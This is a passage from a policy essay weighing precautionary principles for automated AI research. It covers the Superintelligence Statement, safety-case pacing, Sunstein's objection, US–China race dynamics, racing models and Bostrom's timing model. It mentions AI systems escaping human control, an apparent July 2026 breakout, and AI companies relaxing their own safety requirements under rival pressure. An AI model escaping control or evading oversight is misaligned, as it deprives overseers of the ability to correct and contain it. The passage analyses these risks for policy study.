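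Sachs admits that the regulator needs expert staff and that a poorly funded review may be only a "fig leaf". He mentions the lax federal oversight before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures applied a principle of this kind to AI by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The statement, which has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the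 project. Its preface describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

The proposed ban contains both halves of the strong version, but the condition for lifting it is unusual. A company that satisfied a regulator would still have to wait for scientists in general to agree. The requirement for public buy-in, which isn't evidence of safety, reflects the view that people should have a say in whether anyone takes such a risk with their lives, however good the safety case looks to experts.

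The signatories wanted to prohibit superintelligence, not automated AI research. But automated research is one way of reaching superintelligence, so a government would have to decide when the research gets close enough to fall under the prohibition. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the demand as covering any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. On that reading, an AI system that speeds up training code would probably be allowed, but one that designs its own successor might not be.

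The policy analyst Dean Ball objected specifically to the burden of proof. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how existing research would continue under a ban "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had thought the condition was a compromise meant to please people like Ball.

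Ball has a point, because finding out whether powerful systems are safe requires research on them, and a strict ban could stop that research too. But this is mainly a drafting problem. American drug law bans companies from selling untested drugs but allows them to run clinical trials. Zvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone could strictly prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as Sachs would for chemicals.

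### Pacing by safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some AI policy specialists want to use safety cases to control the speed of AI development. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes how this would work. A company that wants to deploy a model has to convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it fails, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. This procedure applies the strong version of the precautionary principle and lets the auditors decide how much proof is enough.

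Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI development to slow down but objects to this way of doing it. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects a kind of safetywashing, in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. Vague standards would also make it easy to favour one company over its competitors.

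The halt might also come too late. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Some dangers don't depend on deployment, since a thief could steal a company's methods and build the dangerous model elsewhere. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to rivals than a slowdown that requires sacrifice now, so it does less to bring about an agreement.

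The timing problem is especially serious for automated AI research because the systems do their work inside the company, perhaps months before the public sees the resulting model. A safety case required only before public release would not cover any of this research. The auditors would also need to approve internal use, or the government would need a different tool. Westover prefers direct limits on using AI for AI research, such as waiting periods and caps on computing power.

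Westover lists as a more minor problem that the halt might last so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. This looks more serious given the claim that nobody can make the case that a dangerous model is safe. If the auditors are strict, the halt lasts until someone invents a reliable way to make that case. That could take years, but Westover puts the American lead over China at several months. If that pressure makes the auditors lenient, approval becomes the formality that Westover fears.

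The safetywashing claim is only a prediction, and drug regulation shows that an approval process can impose real limits. But drug regulators can rely on clinical trials. Until AI auditors have something comparable, Westover's worry seems justified.

### If nobody can meet the burden

One reply is that a burden of proof nobody can meet is a reason to stop the activity rather than to lower the burden. Regulators don't let a company sell a dangerous new drug just because the company doesn't know how to test it.

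The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an argument of this kind in the magazine *Nautilus*, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. They wanted companies to bear the burden of showing that their AI is safe. They argued that to control a superintelligent system, people would have to be able to explain its choices, predict them, and check both the explanations and the predictions. They believed this was impossible for systems that can improve themselves, and that merely probable safety was unacceptable when so much was at stake. They concluded that it was wiser to pause.

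Their conclusion depends on an extremely high standard, that probable safety is never enough. People have only probable grounds for trusting bridges, vaccines or aircraft software, so the objection would apply to far more than AI. Their claim that control is impossible in principle is also much stronger than Westover's claim that nobody knows how to demonstrate safety now. Anyone who accepts only Westover's claim has a reason to support a halt that could end if people learn how to demonstrate safety.

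The reply is more convincing when a safe system could pass the standard. If auditors had a test that safe systems usually pass and dangerous ones usually fail, a failure would be evidence of danger, and lowering the standard would defeat its purpose. But if safe and dangerous systems would both fail because the science is missing, failing would not be evidence that a particular system is dangerous. A government could still have good reason to stop, but that reason would be the original evidence of a threat, and the safety case would add only a condition for starting again.

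That seems to be roughly the present situation with the most capable models. It isn't a reason for auditors to approve them, because under the strong version missing science counts against the proponent, and the companies are in the best position to pay for the research that would supply it. But a government that adopts the rule should acknowledge that it is imposing a halt with no known end, and judge the rule on that basis. The drug company's rivals can't sell the untested drug in the same country either, but a state that halts its own AI companies has no assurance that foreign ones will stop.

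### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic has already applied a milder reversal of the burden to one of its own models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because the model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

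Anthropic therefore treated missing proof of safety as a reason to act, as the strong version requires, but its remedy was far short of a halt. It still released the model, with added protections against its use for such weapons, and made the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model) harder to steal. Anthropic was both the proponent and the judge, with no outside gatekeeper of the kind Sachs has in mind.

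A government could write a similar rule for automated AI research. If a company couldn't rule out that its systems could do most of the research without people, it would have to isolate those systems more strictly, protect them better against theft and keep human approval for important steps. Such a rule would use up less of a country's lead than a halt, and better protection against theft might preserve some of that lead. The rule would do less than a halt to slow the research, which could still move too fast for the people who are supposed to approve it.

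## Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that "it leads in no direction at all". The strong version seems to clearly require a government to restrict automated AI research, but it also counts against the restriction, which might do serious harm too and which nobody has shown to be safe.

### The argument

In his 2003 article, Sunstein works with a very demanding strong version, under which governments must regulate any plausible danger to people or the environment, however thin the evidence and even at high cost. The argument he builds on this has four steps:

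1. The strong version rules out any course of action that might cause serious harm, even when the evidence for that harm is thin.
2. Regulating is a course of action, and so is doing nothing.
3. In the cases people argue about, regulation, inaction and everything in between might each cause serious harm.
4. So the strong version rules out all of them.

A government can't get around this by declining to choose, because that would be inaction, which the principle also forbids.

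Most people already accept that inaction can be dangerous, so Sunstein focuses mostly on the dangers of regulation. One is that regulation can create a substitute risk. A country that bans nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more coal and other fossil fuels, which contribute to global warming. Solar power might avoid both problems, but in 2003 Sunstein had doubts about its cost and feasibility. If the country closed only half its nuclear plants, it would keep some of the accident risk and add some of the pollution.

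Regulation can also do harm by holding back a benefit. When a government demands long testing before a drug goes on sale, it protects patients from bad drugs, but some people die waiting for good ones. Sunstein thinks regulators can't use a precautionary principle to decide whether long testing or quick approval is the cautious choice.

Sunstein's most sweeping point is that any regulation might cause deaths just by being expensive. His example is the proposal to cut the US limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. But by one estimate, every $7.25 million of regulatory spending causes one death, presumably because people with less money tend to have worse health. At that rate, the new limit could cause almost 30 deaths a year. Another estimate is one death per $15 million. Researchers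 dispute whether the effect exists, and Sunstein endorses none of the numbers, but someone who wants to act on unproven harms can't dismiss this one for being unproven.

### Why the principle still seems to give advice

Sunstein argues that strong precaution forbids everything, yet many people get definite advice from it. He attributes this to their noticing some of the risks and overlooking others.

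Part of the cause is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made many Americans fear nuclear power. France relies heavily on nuclear power but has had no serious health problems from it and has no strong movement to ban it. It takes several steps of reasoning to see the danger of a ban, which is that it leads to more coal use.

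Loss aversion works in the same direction. People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and in experiments, people who had been given a coffee mug valued it far more than those who hadn't. The side effects of a new drug feel like a loss, but the lives it would save are a gain nobody has had yet, so people give them less weight.

People also overlook how a change in one place affects the rest of a system. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region, and many of them, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters. They added cattle, for example, without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land. The few who succeeded either took small, reversible steps or looked at all the effects together.

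Something similar happened in New York City in 1993, when parents demanded that schools remove their asbestos insulation. A child's risk of cancer from the insulation was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. Once the parents learned that removing it would close the schools for weeks, they turned against the idea.

Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to probability. In one experiment, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, they would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

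These experiments are about mugs, money and shocks, so the link to precautionary principles is Sunstein's own inference. It is plausible, and it would apply to AI as well. An official who investigated the July 2026 breakout can easily imagine a loss of control, and one who has spent a career studying China a rival racing ahead. Each could think the strong version gives a clear instruction, yet they would draw opposite instructions from it.

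But biases don't always favour precaution. The legal scholar David Dana, whom Sachs cites, argues that people avoid certain, immediate losses even when accepting them would prevent larger losses later. On that view, a precautionary principle can correct this bias. Sunstein partly agrees. He accepts that short-sighted or overoptimistic officials neglect slow dangers, and that the principle might help in practice by drawing attention to them. A vivid fear can also be well founded.

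### Setting a threshold

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall, who wrote *Risk and Precaution* (2011), objects that any risk at all triggers the principle in Sunstein's version, whereas most formulations mention severe dangers. The Rio Declaration does mention them, but the Wingspread Statement, the standard example of strong precaution, does not. Sunstein had also written, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. So Randall's point is better read as an improvement to the strong version than as a correction of Sunstein.

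Limiting the precautionary principle to serious harm improves it, as pesticides show. Sunstein mentions a study, which he doesn't endorse, estimating that a ban on certain widely used pesticides would add between $5.90 and $8.60 a year to a household's food bill. If there were credible evidence that these pesticides cause serious illness, the limited principle would support a ban, because the higher food bill is too small a harm to count against it. The regulator would still have to check that farmers didn't switch to something worse, but if they had a safer alternative, the principle would no longer forbid both the pesticides and the ban.

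Steel treats climate change in the same way. As Manson explains in his review of Steel, unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. Steel counts the warming as a catastrophe and the tax as a much smaller harm. Manson complains that Steel never says what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This omission matters little when one harm is plainly much larger, but it would matter a great deal if both were close to the threshold for catastrophe.

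One drawback of the threshold of harm is that the principle no longer covers smaller harms, which the Wingspread participants wanted to include. A more basic weakness is that the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of the precaution also reach the threshold. Steel makes this point about a fixed threshold of evidence, which some defenders of precaution have proposed, but it also applies to a threshold of harm.

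The problem arises even with some pesticides. DDT can damage health and the environment, but in some poor countries it is the cheapest and most effective way to fight malaria. Both allowing and banning it could do serious harm, and a higher threshold for precaution would help only if it happened to fall between the two harms.

### When one risk is larger

Randall also accuses Sunstein of assuming that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. The European case studies of asbestos and other hazards suggest that they usually aren't, and Steel draws the same lesson from the history of regulation. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined supposed conflicts between risks and found that many were hypothetical, never arose in practice, or had already been dealt with by the regulation itself.

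Sachs gives the example of phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic and can disrupt the development of children's sex organs. Congress banned several from toys in 2008. Manufacturers might have replaced them with something more dangerous, but nobody had evidence of that, and Sachs sees no reason to give a speculative risk the same weight as a documented one.

This reply misreads Sunstein slightly. His argument requires both risks to be large and plausible enough to trigger the principle, but they need not be equal. Even if one is ten times as large as the other, the strong version as he defines it still forbids both options.

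The reply replaces that version with a better one, under which a government compares the threats and acts against the larger one. Randall adds that a precaution shouldn't raise the overall level of threat. A government can often follow this advice without exact probabilities, because it may be obvious which threat is larger. For phthalates, it was enough to know which harm the evidence supported.

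The drawback is that the amended principle starts to look like ordinary weighing. Sunstein doesn't object to weighing, but he says that the amended principle is "much less distinctive". That seems right, though it matters little to a regulator who wants to make a good decision, whatever the method is called. A more serious problem is that the two threats are hardest to compare when little is known about either, which is when people most want a precautionary principle.

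### Confining the principle to the activity under review

Sachs avoids the contradiction differently, by applying the burden of proof only to the product or activity under review. In his view, lawmakers should consider a regulation's foreseeable side effects when they write it, but they don't have to prove it safe before they pass it.

Sachs's best example is the licensing of doctors. All fifty American states forbid people to practise medicine until they show they are qualified. This protects patients from incompetent treatment but also limits the number of doctors. When Sachs wrote in 2011, 65 million Americans lived in areas with a shortage of health workers, and the government estimated that these areas needed another 16,643 primary care doctors. Lives are at risk with or without licensing, yet legislators had no trouble deciding which policy was more cautious.

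The example shows that governments can put the burden of proof on one side without being paralysed. It is weaker evidence that the principle determined which side they chose. The legislators presumably compared the risks and thought that unqualified surgeons were a worse danger than a shortage of qualified ones.

Sachs also wants laws to account for the risks they create. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants banned DDT worldwide but let countries register to keep using it against mosquitoes. US drug regulators have faster procedures for important new drugs but still require approval. Provisions like these address side effects that lawmakers already know about, and they make strong precaution much more practical than Sunstein suggests.

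People may use a limit on the principle's scope to ignore what they know. The philosopher Per Sandin defended a narrow scope with the example of antibiotics before surgery. He argued that giving a patient antibiotics is a precaution against infection, and that the possibility of bacteria becoming resistant belongs to a different discussion. Steel replies that doctors deciding when to prescribe antibiotics have every reason to consider resistance. This criticism applies less to Sachs, who accepts that lawmakers should look at side effects. But they then need a way to decide how much a side effect matters, and the burden of proof doesn't provide one.

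Other philosophers have tried to justify the narrow scope by arguing that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. This doesn't help much, because regulating is itself an act that can cause harm. A government that regulates to prevent harm is acting on the weaker duty, and if the regulation causes harm, the government has broken the stronger one. This would happen, for example, if a state restricted its AI companies and lost its security as a result.

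### Strong precaution in the three-option case

Sunstein's closest example to AI is US Navy exercises that may injure whales and other marine mammals. Suspending the exercises would protect the animals but may leave the country less prepared for war. Automated AI research presents the same kind of choice, with much more at stake on both sides.

| Option | Serious harm that might follow | Verdict of the unqualified strong version |
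|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | People lose control of AI systems | Forbidden |
| Restrict the research alone | A rival reaches decisive capabilities first | Forbidden |
| Slow down within the lead | Either of these, if the safety work is unfinished when research resumes or the rival catches up unnoticed | Forbidden |

Slowing down may well be the least dangerous of the three options, but the unqualified strong version of the principle would still forbid it if it posed any serious and plausible threat.

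A threshold no longer solves the problem when the subject is AI. In the pesticide case, the regulator could count serious illness and disregard a few dollars on the food bill, but a rival's victory in AI is too serious to disregard. If the principle applies only to catastrophes, it covers both a loss of control over AI and a permanent loss of the country's security. The likelihood of the second depends on evidence about the rival. Neither is proven, but both would probably meet a requirement of scientific or political plausibility.

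The government could raise the threshold until only one of the dangers remained, for example by counting only outcomes that threaten all of humanity, which might exclude defeat by a rival. It would need a reason for choosing that threshold other than that it produces the desired answer. Even then, a rival that raced ahead carelessly might lose control of its own systems, so the restriction could contribute to the outcome the government was trying to prevent.

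Comparing the dangers would settle the matter if one were clearly greater. Past regulation doesn't show which is greater here, because a needless ban on asbestos or phthalates would not have put a country's survival at risk. The government would have to argue from the facts about AI and about its rival, and people who know those facts well still disagree.

Sachs's approach gives an answer. If the burden of proof falls only on the AI companies, their research stops until they meet it, regardless of the rival. That is consistent, but ignoring a possible catastrophe for the sake of consistency would be a strange way for a government to be cautious. The government could add an exemption, as the negotiators did for DDT, and let the companies resume if the rival came close, which would amount to slowing down within the lead.

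The exemption for DDT works because spraying against mosquitoes is only one use of the chemical, and the ban still covers the others. With AI, the exempt activity would be the same research that the government had judged too dangerous. The companies would resume it under pressure from a rival, whether or not anyone had made it safer. An exemption could still be the best policy available, but justifying it would require comparing the two dangers.

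Sunstein's objection therefore defeats an unqualified strong version in this case, but it doesn't show that every version forbids all three options. The weak version forbids none of them, and a version that ranked the two catastrophes, or preferred the option with the least bad worst outcome, could recommend one. To rule out all such versions, a critic would need a more general argument, such as the formal one the philosopher Martin Peterson published in 2006.

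## The risks that restriction itself creates

The objection that strong precaution forbids everything applies to AI only if a restriction could itself be catastrophic. The main reason to think so is rival-state risk. In practice, the worry is that the United States would restrict automated AI research and China would not. The argument has five steps:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
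3. China would overtake during the restriction.
4. Its lead would then be decisive and lasting.
5. That outcome would be about as bad as a loss of control.

If any of these steps fails, a restriction could still be costly, but it would not be catastrophic for this reason.

### How close China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. In spring 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In November the China analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

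Estimates of America's lead over China in AI depend heavily on the measure. In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on a popular index that favours agent tasks and short coding problems, but about four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

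These figures measure how long ago American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now. A government considering a restriction needs to know how long China would take to reach the current American level, which is harder to estimate. Extrapolating from the trends of two fast-improving Chinese companies, scaling01 predicted that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview eight to nine months after its April release, give or take several months.

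Public models may also not reflect the best that each side has. scaling01 suspects that American companies are holding back their strongest models, which would make the real gap larger. Chinese companies also seem to have begun withholding their best models.

The trend is disputed too. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by a state newspaper, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips. The first step of the argument is still the best supported. China is close enough that stopping for a year would put the American lead at risk, though a delay of two or three months probably would not.

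### Whether China would hold back too

There are good reasons to expect China to race. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported low expectations of a serious agreement on AI. Both governments think AI will decide which country has the military and economic advantage, and neither trusts the other. The visit did produce a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Anthropic's chief executive praises in a footnote to his latest essay. The hotline doesn't limit anyone's research, but the two governments could use it for more than reporting incidents.

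The historical evidence is mixed. *The history, epistemology and strategy*, a study of technological restraint, finds that states have held back promising technologies more often than people assume, though it doesn't conclude that restraint would be easy or wise for AI. The Soviet Union, however, ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons, because the treaty had no effective means of verification.

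The Soviet example comes from the philosopher Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a long survey from March 2026. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. He doubts that AI development is a true prisoner's dilemma, in which racing always pays. His example uses invented probabilities of human extinction:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
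|---|---|---|
| **State races** | 50 percent, otherwise a world led by the state (if it gets there first) | 50 percent, otherwise a world led by the state |
| **State holds back** | 60 percent, otherwise a world led by the rival | 10 percent, otherwise a world somewhere in between |

If the rival races, the state should race too, because that lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a world it prefers. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk. So each side wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can catch only a hare alone.

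The choice also depends on how much the state dislikes the rival's victory. The state might value a world it leads at 1, extinction at 0, a world led by the rival at *v*, and the in-between world at (1 + *v*) / 2, halfway between its own lead and the rival's. If the rival holds back, racing is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2, so holding back is better whenever *v* is more than one ninth. The state can therefore strongly dislike the rival's victory and still prefer joint restraint, unless it considers that victory almost as bad as extinction.

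Carlsmith accepts that different probabilities would give a different game, and that a government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy will race whatever the other side does. More practically, he warns that in a stag hunt, a state that announces that its rival is bound to race may cause it to do so. The second step is therefore likely but not certain, and the first state's conduct can affect it. It also doesn't apply to a joint pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument between a supporter and an opponent, makes fun of critics who answer every proposal for a joint pause as if China would be free to carry on.

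### Whether China would overtake

A country with fewer chips can catch up by using them better. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stops completely and a rival with equally good methods has a tenth of its computing power, the rival needs about 3.3 halvings to catch up, which takes a little over two years. With a hundredth, it needs about four and a half years.

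Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. By the same arithmetic, China would need almost two years to catch up, while extending the benchmark trends gives eight or nine months. Neither figure is reliable. China's methods might improve faster than the estimate assumes if it automated its own AI research, or more slowly if the whole field did less research during a pause.

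A restriction on automated AI research also wouldn't stop American companies completely, since people could continue the work. If the rival needs *L* months to reach the leader's present level, and the restricted leader moves at a fraction *r* of the rival's speed, the rival catches up after *L* / (1 − *r*) months. With *L* at 8.5 months, the rival catches up in 8.5 months if the leader halts completely, but in 17 months if the restriction leaves the leader half as fast as the rival.

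China might also slow down because its companies learn from American models. In a distillation attack, a company uses many fake accounts to query a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

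*America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends largely on American models, slowing the American ones would slow both countries. It adds that coordination among American companies alone might then be nearly as effective as a global agreement, and much faster. The essay calls this speculation, because nobody has measured how much of a typical Chinese model comes from American work. A simpler reason to take the idea seriously is that copying can bring a company up to the level of the models it copies, but not past them. To overtake American companies, Chinese companies would have to make new advances themselves, with less computing power. The third step is plausible for a long, complete halt but weak for a short or partial slowdown.

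### Whether the lead would be decisive, and how bad that would be

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the best-developed case that falling behind would matter. If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. A military could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which could widen the lead.

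But *2028* also objects to the word "race", because the competition has no finish line where one side wins for good. Recent history supports that. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, yet China has kept following a few months behind. If the American industry fell behind, it could presumably learn from Chinese models in the same way.

A few months would be decisive only if AI progress became so fast that the leader moved out of reach before anyone could respond. Automated AI research might produce such a jump. But people in any country are also most likely to lose control of their systems when progress is very fast. So a restriction would do the most harm in the same scenario where full speed is most dangerous. This fourth step is the most speculative of the five.

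The last step depends as much on values as on facts. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and some of those people refuse or change sides. Anthropic's paper warns that AI could remove this limit. A regime that no longer depended on human enforcers might never fall. But people under such a regime would still be alive, and their descendants might find a way out that nobody has thought of, whereas extinction is final. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit a real trade-off here. That seems fair, though the trade-off doesn't make the two outcomes equally bad.

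If each of the argument's five steps had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have about a 17 percent chance. With these numbers, which are only illustrative, the argument is probably wrong, but it still describes a danger that no careful government would dismiss. The argument that restriction could lead to catastrophe is reasonably serious for a long halt by one country, but much weaker for a slowdown that ends before that country loses its lead.

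### Amodei's case against a pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause but wants AI companies to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks one or two extra years spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

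Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they can't. So even in his view, beating China can't justify every level of risk.

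Amodei expects that coordination among companies would let them slow down without giving up the American lead. This works only while the lead lasts. After that, the companies would have to speed up again or bring China into the agreement. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic's *2028* describes two ways the AI competition between the United States and China could go. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls and stops distillation attacks, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Democracies then have time to set the rules for AI. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China spreads cheap AI through its economy, its armed forces and much of the developing world.

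The scenarios help show the harm a smaller American lead might do, but they are poor evidence that a restriction would be catastrophic. Even in the bad scenario, the Chinese models are slightly behind. Neither scenario includes a loss of control or an American restriction on AI research. Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its competitors. A lead of 12 to 24 months would still make a restriction safer, because the United States could use some of it to slow down.

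### A race that is dangerous whoever wins

*2028* warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modeled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they first circulated in 2013.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

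Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. If the other team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* − *d* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which means when *s* is greater than *d* / *e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake is *d* / *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls by half, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

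The model supports using a lead for safety, but a leader that slows down by more than its lead allows will lose to a less careful team. The model also suggests that reducing hostility between two countries can improve safety as much as extending the lead.

A more surprising result is that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is only just behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the Institute for Progress's advice to gather more intelligence on Chinese AI companies. But the model leaves out agreements between rivals, and intelligence can help a government check that a rival is keeping an agreement. The model also assumes a single winner and a single moment of danger, so it is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for estimating the size of the risk.

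Governments have taken such risks before. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The United States had begun its nuclear weapons project partly because it feared a German bomb, and it went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered.

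AI companies' own safety rules have allowed for the same pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, and it had to announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision, because the company reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. To trigger either clause, a competitor would have had to be careless as well as ahead. But each company would judge for itself whether a competitor was careless, and it would have strong commercial reasons to conclude that one was.

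### Delayed cures

A restriction could also lead to deaths by delaying medical progress. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence that worked as intended could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising that average to about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, building it immediately would increase life expectancy if the risk *x* of killing everyone were below about 97 percent, since (1 − *x*) × 1,400 would then be more than 40.

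This number depends on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 percent. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but a restriction would usually only delay it.

Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. Safety research lowers the risk of disaster each year, but people keep dying while they wait. Another year of delay is worthwhile, roughly, if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than people's chance of dying that year. In most of his cases, the best delay is short, often a few years at most. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. Under the model, it is best never to launch when the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

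The assumed yearly death rate strongly affects the result. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom uses 2.5 percent, from spreading deaths evenly over 40 remaining years. Carlsmith prefers 0.75 percent, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, so the lower rate seems better for judging a delay of a few years. Carlsmith also allows for a 0.1 percent yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilization. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks safety research could easily do that for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

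The model also counts only people alive today. Future generations would lose everything in a disaster but little from a short delay, so including them favours more caution. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that leaving them out is correct. The model also averages over living people whose interests differ, since the old and the sick have more to gain from speed than the young. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that apparently nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in severe danger for a possible cure.

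Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. This counts against restricting automated AI research early, but only if developers can still stop at the end. A system might escape during development, or a close rival might make developers unwilling to pause.

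### A halt that never ends

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including that a temporary halt becomes a permanent ban and nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith describes a problem with inspections that might contribute to this. To approve the next stage of AI development, international inspectors would have to see how a country builds its systems. If some inspectors might be working for China, the United States would expect its secrets to leak, and China would have the same fear about the United States. The two countries might therefore find it easier to agree on a halt than on how to lift it.

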